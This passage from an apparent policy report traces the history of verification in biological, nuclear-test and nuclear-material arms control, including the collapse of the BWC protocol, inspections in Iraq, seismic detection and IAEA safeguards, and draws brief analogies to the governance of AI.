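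In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol or any revision of it. The administration's main reason was that the protocol would not catch cheats. It argued that thousands of laboratories and factories could hide weapons work, that a violator would leave that site off its declaration, and that a clean report from visitors might create false confidence. Supporters replied that the protocol would make cheating riskier, because a violator would have to maintain a false story through years of reports and visits. Nobody, they said, expected it to prove compliance. They also pointed out that the United States had helped create the weakness it objected to, by pressing for fewer declarations and weaker visits.

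The second American objection was that visits could expose commercial secrets. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits throughout the talks, whereas the chemical industry had supported the chemical weapons treaty. European governments answered that hosts could control access, and British trial visits to drug and biotechnology plants suggested that companies could protect their secrets. Drug companies still had more reason for caution than chemical firms, because living samples can reproduce, and a few cells taken by an inspector may be enough to reproduce a company's whole product.

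American officials also feared that declarations would reveal gaps in the country's defences against biological attack. In September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed several secret American projects. In one, officials had built a small plant from ordinary commercial equipment to learn how easily someone else could build one unnoticed. The government called the work defensive. Critics replied that the United States would have treated such a plant in Iran or Russia as evidence of a violation. The project supported both sides of the argument over inspections, since it showed that inspectors might find little evidence and why other countries wanted inspections.

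The final dispute was over trade. Western countries restrict exports of equipment and organisms that could help a weapons programme. Iran and several other developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen these controls, and the United States feared that it would. European governments applied the same controls but were prepared to accept the draft.

The protocol might have failed even if the United States had not rejected it, because other countries also had objections. The American rejection spared them from having to state those objections openly. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference was suspended for a year. The mandate still formally exists, and the BWC Working Group deliberately left it untouched in its 2025 draft, but the negotiators have not met since 2001.

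### Verification returns to the agenda

The parties reopened the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over that decision, said it broke "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group covers seven subjects, including verification, and works by consensus. Its members disagree on what verification should mean. Longterm Wiki's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a split between supporters of binding rules with mandatory inspections and those who prefer voluntary measures.

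The draft of October 2025 would postpone that choice. It proposes another group to study mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, ways to investigate suspected violations and whether to create an inspection agency. The group would report to the review conference after next, in 2032. After four years of negotiation, states may therefore agree only to negotiate further. In August 2026 the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, suggested that the 2027 conference might carry out some decisions immediately.

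Delegates had agreed on about half of the text by the end of their December 2025 session, as CBW Events reported at the time, and on 93.5 per cent by the end of August 2026, including passages agreed only informally. These figures overstate progress, because no passage is final until everyone accepts the whole report. In August American diplomats questioned the words "legally binding" in the section on verification, and the issue was still open three days later. On the last day of the session, delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on what the future group would discuss, according to a United Nations transcript. The text takes its categories from the treaty's prohibition.

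Export controls remain contested, as they were in 2001, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Russia and Iran have also objected repeatedly, and either could block the report under the consensus rule. The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Bencini warned in August that the whole process could collapse if that session ends without agreement.

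On 23 September 2025, US President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Kremlin's spokesman called the idea brilliant, a rare point of agreement between the two governments. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) treats the speech as a real change of tone from a country that had resisted verification for decades.

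The proposal has had little content so far. The White House published no plan, and American diplomats held a lunchtime event that December instead of submitting a paper to the working group. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench points out that he mentioned verification again at the end of his speech but didn't connect it to AI.

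Software of this kind could compare a country's reports with its scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, and flag places that deserve a closer look, but someone would still need the right to visit them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that the American proposal could improve how countries share and interpret information but cannot replace a verification system that those countries have not agreed to.

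### What inspectors found in Iraq, and what they could not prove

The BWC has never had inspectors, so the best evidence on what biological inspection can do comes from Iraq. The Security Council's 1991 disarmament order to Iraq also covered biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, whose inspectors could go anywhere, at any time, with almost no notice. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, as the Council required.

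Iraq told the first biological inspectors that it had done only a little defensive research, and they could not disprove this for nearly four years. They had been inside Al Hakam, a large desert plant that Iraq said made animal feed, and the equipment there was consistent with that claim.

Foreign suppliers' records exposed the programme by showing that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, mostly in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the supply would have lasted nearly two centuries, and the medium keeps for only a few years. It had also arrived in large drums, while hospital laboratories buy small containers. Inspectors could not find about 17 tonnes of it, which Iraq claimed it had sent to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it.

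Under this pressure Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents for weapons at Al Hakam, but it still denied having filled any weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and it led inspectors to a farm where more than half a million pages of documents were hidden. In 1996 Iraqi workers demolished Al Hakam under the inspectors' supervision.

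The inspectors exposed Iraq's persistent lies by comparing what it had bought with what it could plausibly use. Few inspectors will have such favourable conditions, because Iraq had lost a war, was under sanctions and had no right to refuse access. Even so, Iraq took four years to make its first admission, and it made a full one only after a defection.

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A new commission, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002 under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. The question by then was whether Iraq had anything left of its biological weapons programme, rather than whether it had ever had one. Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed its remaining biological weapons in 1991, but it had kept no convincing records. The inspectors again used the growth medium as evidence, calculating that Iraq could have made more anthrax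 than it admitted.

UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its programmes. Blix told the Security Council that the missing material might exist but that nobody should assume it did. The American and British governments treated the gaps in Iraq's account as evidence of hidden weapons. They also relied on an Iraqi defector's story about mobile biological laboratories, which turned out to be false. They invaded Iraq in March 2003.

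A large American-led search afterwards found no biological weapons. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its stock in 1991 and 1992 and abandoned the programme after Al Hakam was demolished. Iraqi scientists later told interrogators that they had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too frightened of him to say where.

Inspectors can prove a violation by finding one hidden plant, but they cannot prove that a country has no weapons programme, however many empty buildings they search. They can show only that a programme of a certain size would probably have left traces, and that they looked in the right places and found none. Iraq made this harder by keeping its disarmament secret, which removed the records that could have confirmed it. An agreement that requires a country to show it has no programme therefore needs rules on what records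 to keep and how much evidence the other parties will accept.

### Impossible, or only refused

Fluegel reports that some specialists now think true verification of the BWC may be impossible, because the equipment and methods used to make medicines can also make weapons. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, a tank that can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports that officials once considered restrictions on breweries. A violator also doesn't need a large stockpile, since it can grow a small culture into a large one when war approaches. Inspectors might therefore find nothing in a country that could produce weapons within weeks.

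These arguments are strongest for small programmes. A few scientists in an ordinary laboratory would probably escape any inspection system that governments would tolerate, and checks on AI research face a similar problem. The Soviet programme, by contrast, employed tens of thousands of people and needed mass-production plants, test ranges and weapons to carry the agents. Even with limited access and uncooperative hosts, visitors saw that something was wrong at the first four sites they entered.

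Checks can also be weak in any one year and still expose a long programme. Suppose that visits, purchase records and declarations together had a 20 per cent chance each year of revealing a large violation, and that each year's chance was independent of the others. Over ten years the chance of discovery would be

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or nearly nine in ten. The expanded Soviet programme ran for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. The same checks would offer much less protection against a programme that needed only one year to succeed. The real chance for biological inspections is unknown, because no country has ever had to submit to them under the BWC.

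Proof of compliance is thus impossible in biology, but governments never tried more modest verification that might have caught a programme on the Soviet scale. They refused it mainly to protect their secrets and their control over trade. War on the Rocks attributes the protocol's failure to such disputes and adds that they were harder to settle because the technology makes weapons work so difficult to separate from legitimate industry. A government has less reason to expose its companies and defences when inspectors have only a moderate chance of catching a cheat.

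Even without inspectors, the ban has had some effect. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many experts feared, and CBW Events gives the BWC much of the credit. The weapons' unreliability explains this at least as well, and the two causes are hard to separate because most governments had little wish to use the weapons they gave up. The treaty did not restrain the Soviet Union, which did want them.

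## Nuclear testing: from informal moratoria to a monitoring network

Governments have tried to stop nuclear tests with informal promises, a partial treaty and a complete ban that has never taken effect. A country that cannot test struggles to develop new kinds of nuclear weapons, so a halt slows an arms race without anyone having to count warheads. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect from abroad than biological work, because an explosion shakes the ground and often releases radioactive material.

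### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one. The timing angered President Dwight Eisenhower, but the idea interested him. Fallout had made testing unpopular around the world, and in 1954 he had complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. His science adviser, James Killian, thought a halt would preserve the American lead in weapons design, but the Defense Department expected it to do military harm.

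Before pausing, both sides tested as much as they could. Eisenhower enlarged that summer's series in case he later announced a pause, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between the two rivals. In August he offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October while negotiators in Geneva worked on a permanent ban. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October. It carried out two more in the first days of November, after the pause was due to begin, but Eisenhower overlooked them.

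The Americans entered the talks believing that seismographs could detect underground tests down to about 5 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that, judging by data from the last American tests, the limit was nearer 20 kilotons. A ban would therefore need either many more monitoring stations or an exemption for underground tests up to that size, which was larger than the Hiroshima bomb (about 15 kilotons). Soviet scientists, on instructions from their government, disputed the new evidence. In February 1959 a senior State Department official said privately that the main American aim was now to avoid blame for the talks' failure.

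The agreed suspension expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower declared the United States free to test but held back, and the Soviet government promised to refrain as long as the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Eisenhower had also approved a series of nuclear tests for January 1960. Each had a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, and no foreign instrument could have detected it. CNA considers that tests of this kind violated at least the spirit of the moratorium.

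American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have done it too much political damage. Officials in Washington still worried that it might start. In June, after a hostile meeting with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna, President John F. Kennedy discussed with congressional leaders how to end the test-ban talks so that the Soviets would appear to be at fault. In July his defence secretary recommended preparing to test.

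The Soviet Union resumed testing first, announcing its decision on 30 August and exploding a device two days later. The foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), an American official history, counts 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, 14 of them larger than a megaton (1,000 kilotons). The United States had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure after 1958. It managed an underground test on 15 September, but the hurried series that followed had little scientific value, and US atmospheric testing did not resume until April 1962.

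Kennedy concluded that a pause without inspection favoured the more secretive side. In his televised address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), he said the Soviets had been preparing for many months while they negotiated, and he promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He had considered another pause with American laboratories on standby but rejected it, because first-rate scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never take place. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, gave a different account. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of American records, he said the United States was ahead in weapons development and his country could not let it keep that advantage.

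As far as anyone has shown, the promise not to test weapons held for almost three years. The Soviet Union gained its advantage by preparing to test, which the moratorium did not forbid and outsiders could not see. A pause in AI training would have the same gap if developers could keep collecting chips and designing the next model.

### How seismologists identify a test

An underground explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock, sending waves through the earth. The fastest are compression waves, which reach stations thousands of kilometres away within minutes. Shear waves, which move the rock from side to side, and surface waves arrive later. The waves reach each station at a different time, and analysts use the differences to work out where and when the waves started. A source ten kilometres down must be an earthquake, because nobody can put a bomb that deep.

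For shallower events, analysts compare the types of wave. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces relatively stronger shear and surface waves. The difference is usually clear in a large event, but in a small one the slower waves can disappear into the background noise. Small earthquakes are also very common, with roughly ten times as many for each step down in magnitude.

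Magnitude measures the height of the waves after a correction for distance, and one unit means a tenfold difference. For explosions in the hard rock of the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, seismologists commonly use this relation:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45. A 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.1. Because 150 times the energy adds only 1.6 units, a small error in the magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield. The relation also depends on the rock. The ground under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves, and a common relation there is 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield). An analyst who applied this relation to a 150-kiloton Soviet test would estimate more than 450 kilotons.

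A country can also muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, where the hot gas expands before it presses on the rock. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, a cavity made the seismic waves about 70 times smaller. A reduction of that size, about 1.85 magnitude units, would bring a one-kiloton test down to magnitude 2.6. There are far too many natural tremors of that magnitude to investigate them all. A larger bomb needs a larger cavity, and the digging is difficult to hide, so the method suits small tests best.

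### Three inspections or seven

In the 1960s, inspectors could settle doubtful cases only by visiting the site to look for drilling equipment, sunken ground or radioactive gas. Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (1962) called the power to make a limited number of such visits the most important part of any system. Khrushchev regarded more than a few visits a year as spying. The Soviet government also feared that inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its nuclear arsenal, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

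The two governments haggled for years over the number of inspections. Time's *world test ban chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961. A misunderstanding made matters worse a year later, when the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets thought the United States would accept two to four inspections, but Dean maintained he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 to accept an offer that Kennedy denied making.

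By early 1963 Khrushchev was proposing three inspections and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and War on the Rocks points out that neither came from a seismologist. In a hypothetical year with 70 unexplained seismic events, five of them secret tests, seven visits to randomly chosen sites would have about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and three visits about 20 per cent, assuming inspectors recognised any test they visited. With only one secret test, the chances would fall to 10 and 4 per cent. Inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious events, but neither three nor seven visits would have guaranteed finding a test. Kennedy also needed a number that a sceptical Senate would accept.

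Soviet and American scientists had suggested installing sealed automatic seismographs inside each country. Khrushchev was willing to have two or three of these "black boxes" on Soviet territory. Kennedy's advisers replied that it would take many more, and that the boxes could not replace on-site inspections while so little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

When the last round of talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections. The negotiators therefore left out underground tests and within ten days agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each country could watch for these from outside with its own instruments. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect in October.

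The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. The superpowers moved their tests underground, where about three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, a possible breach of the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two superpowers avoided publicly criticizing each other over these leaks.

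### From 150 kilotons to zero

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for 16 years, though both said they were observing the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. Many seismologists replied that the government's estimates allowed too little for the difference in rock between the test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, using seismographs and cables in holes close to the bomb. A new protocol in 1990 gave both sides the right to make such measurements, and the treaty took effect that December.

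The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 1996, forbids nuclear explosions of any size. Its designers planned a network of 337 facilities around the world:

| Technology | Facilities | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low sound from explosions in the air |
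| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

Most of the network is already running. The stations send their data to Vienna, where the treaty's organisation analyses them and passes them to member governments, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that suspected a test could also request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have to approve it, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless that treaty's own council stops it.

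No such inspection can take place until the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries that had nuclear reactors when the treaty was drafted. Nine of those ratifications are missing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The rule was meant to ensure that the ban bound every country able to build a bomb, but it also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty out of force, even though 179 countries have ratified it.

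Construction of the network had barely begun when India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. Seismologists recorded India's main explosions on 11 May and Pakistan's on 28 and 30 May, but found no sign of two very small tests that India announced on 13 May. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was smaller than a kiloton, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it, and two weeks later a station in Canada found traces of radioactive xenon. The last had a magnitude of about 6.1, which implies a yield of roughly 160 kilotons if the rock is like that in Kazakhstan. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, says that any country developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it and that "it will be known to all", according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). However, North Korea announced its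 tests, so detecting them is only weak evidence that the network would catch a country trying to hide one. Detection and the sanctions that followed did not stop North Korea from testing again.

### National moratoria and the strain on them

The main nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time the CTBT opened for signature. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in September 1992. Britain, which tested at the Nevada site, stopped too, and France and China followed in 1996. More than 2,000 tests took place before the treaty, and fewer than a dozen since. In January 2026 the world passed its longest period without a nuclear test (Lendon 2026, *Good news*), and by September that period had reached nine years.

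These promises are as informal as those of 1958, but the circumstances are different. Weapons designers were then making rapid progress that depended on tests. By the 1990s the established powers had mature designs, and they learned to maintain them with computer simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. The United States has a further reason for restraint, because China would probably learn more from a general return to testing. By Lendon's figures, the United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45. Any large test would be detected, and a country that broke such an old promise would suffer politically. RSIS notes that many people want the five permanent members of the Security Council to renew their moratoria jointly and promise not to be the first to test.

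The informal arrangement has come under strain since 2023. Russia withdrew its ratification that year to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, but said it would keep its moratorium. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American warheads, and that some people took him to mean missiles. A week later President Vladimir Putin ordered preparations for possible Russian tests. His deputy foreign minister said Russia would resume testing only if the United States did first.

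In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that the United States was ready to conduct low-yield nuclear tests to match those it accuses China and Russia of conducting in secret. His evidence against China was a magnitude 2.75 seismic event that instruments in Kazakhstan recorded on 22 June 2020 (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Yeaw said it was almost certainly an explosion, probably muffled in a cavity. China called the charge "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese test site and no conclusive evidence of an explosion. Floyd said that his organisation had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that its network can detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes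 of TNT or more.

Magnitude alone leaves an explosion's yield very uncertain. By the Kazakhstan relation, an explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 5 tonnes if packed tightly in hard rock, and about 1,600 tonnes if a cavity muffled it as well as the one in Mississippi did. The relation is unreliable for such small explosions and for a different site, but the range would be wide in any case. Yeaw argues that a nuclear power still learns something useful from tests too small for the network, which makes the treaty "basically a fig leaf". Supporters of the treaty can answer that bringing it into force would allow inspectors to visit the site. They can also argue that an experienced nuclear power makes only modest gains from experiments of this size, and that an American response in kind would end a restraint that benefits the United States.

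In April 2026 Floyd proposed that China, Russia and the United States ratify the treaty together, so that none of them would have to go first. None has done so. On 31 August the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the General Assembly that any new test could lead to reciprocal tests and an arms race. Trump's order still stood, with no announced date for a test.

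## Nuclear material and missiles: counting what is scarce

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Long-range missiles are also difficult to make, and they come from a few large factories. Most nuclear agreements have therefore tried to keep track of one or the other. For the same reason, some proposals for controlling AI treat advanced chips like fissile material.

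### The plan for international ownership

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a group of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed a way to give up that monopoly. They doubted that inspectors could prevent an arms race while each country ran its own nuclear plants, because the same plant could serve a power programme or a bomb programme. Their plan gave the dangerous work to a new United Nations authority. According to a paper in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, the authority would have owned every uranium mine and every plant that made fissile material, supplied nuclear fuel to governments, and licensed and inspected their civilian reactors. A country caught mining uranium for itself would have been in violation, whatever reason it gave. The authority would also have spread its plants among many countries,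 so that if one government seized those on its soil, other countries would still have plants on theirs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and barred Security Council members from vetoing those penalties. The United States would hand over its knowledge and its bombs in stages, as the control system began to work. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. He also proposed keeping the veto.

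Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union also expected a Western majority to control the authority. Gromyko's would have had the United States disarm with no way to check whether others were arming. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The talks had deadlocked by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

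Better diplomacy might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. The paper in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection concludes that a frightening new technology and a recent war can win radical proposals wide support, even from sceptics, but that this support may not last.

### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

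The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, left fissile material under national control. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept international inspection. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

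Many governments complain that this bargain is unequal. The ban on acquiring weapons is definite and inspected, while the promise to disarm has no deadline and nobody checks it. The five do not have to open their military plants to inspection. India, which never joined, has called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2017 a large group of countries without nuclear weapons adopted a separate treaty that bans the weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. Defenders of the NPT usually argue that countries without the bomb gain most from it, because it keeps their neighbours from getting one.

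Far fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls President Kennedy's prediction that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten have ever acquired them, though dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, gave them up. The treaty is not the only cause. Germany and Japan, for example, are under American protection and have had less reason to build a bomb.

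### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects the NPT's members under a system called safeguards. A government declares all its nuclear material and reports every change. Inspectors then check the reports by counting, weighing and sampling, and they use seals and cameras to keep track of the material between visits. At the end of each accounting period they work out what is missing:

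material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

In most reactors the fuel is in large assemblies that inspectors can count one by one, so the amount unaccounted for should be zero. Material is harder to track in plants that handle it as powder, liquid or gas, because some sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its books could be wrong by 80 kilograms without any theft. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways an operator might exploit such gaps, such as falsifying shipping records, replacing stolen fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

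Inspectors concentrate on losses large enough to matter. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot exclude that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for waste in manufacturing. The IAEA also estimates how long a well-prepared country would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
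|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as a pure compound | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Uranium-235 is the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Estimates of how long a country would need to convert nuclear material for use in a weapon assume that it has already built and tested everything else it needs. Detection should take about as long as this conversion, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, though the IAEA may accept a longer delay where it has found no sign of secret work.

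Iran's stockpile shows how the figures work. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Iran had enough uranium for about ten weapons by the IAEA's measure. The uranium was in a gaseous compound, so the table gives one to three weeks for converting the first 25 kilograms into weapon parts. Inspectors normally aim to check such material once a month, so a country that removed some just after a visit could finish the parts before the next one.

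The thresholds may also be too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. Moore estimates that adopting the US figure would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA's members would have to pay for these, so the choice of threshold is partly a decision about money. Inspections are already extensive. In a single year, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

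### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear material about twice a year and found nothing missing. But after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which eventually employed thousands of people. One of its enrichment methods used giant electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this wasteful method after the Second World War, and foreign intelligence agencies were not looking for it. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre, near buildings that the inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors did not ask to see the buildings where it was done, because routine inspections covered only declared material.

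After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take the safeguarded, highly enriched fuel for its research reactors and make one bomb before the IAEA could react. American bombing in January 1991 stopped this work, and Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995. The secret enrichment programme was discovered sooner. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying its magnets away from a military site, though Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop them.

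The IAEA's accounts had been correct but incomplete, because nobody had declared the secret plants. In 1993 the organisation began to redesign the system, and in 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing agreement. A country that accepts it must tell the IAEA about uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. It must also report certain exports, such as more than 30 tonnes of reactor-grade graphite sent to one buyer in a year. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal microscopic traces of enriched uranium.

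The Additional Protocol would have opened the other buildings at Tuwaitha to inspectors. It would have helped less with a secret plant elsewhere, because someone would first have had to suspect that the plant existed. The protocol is also voluntary. In 2024 the IAEA had full safeguards agreements with 182 countries, of which 137 also had the Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA was confident for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the rest, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

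### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors analyzed samples and found that it had separated plutonium more than once. They asked to see two sites where they suspected North Korea had hidden the resulting waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

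In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it revived its earlier withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and claimed that only one day of notice remained. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the United Nations does not accept that withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea still tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council had imposed no sanctions on it before that year.

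The inspectors had detected the false declaration within months from a few samples, and other governments then had about fourteen years to act. Those governments never settled on a response that North Korea feared enough to give up the bomb. The obvious alternative to diplomacy was war, in which North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the latest inspections

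In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (PBS News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council passed six resolutions on the nuclear programme, and sanctions badly damaged the Iranian economy.

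In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep at most 300 kilograms of it, and cut its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let the IAEA monitor its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough uranium for one bomb. In exchange the other parties lifted many of their sanctions.

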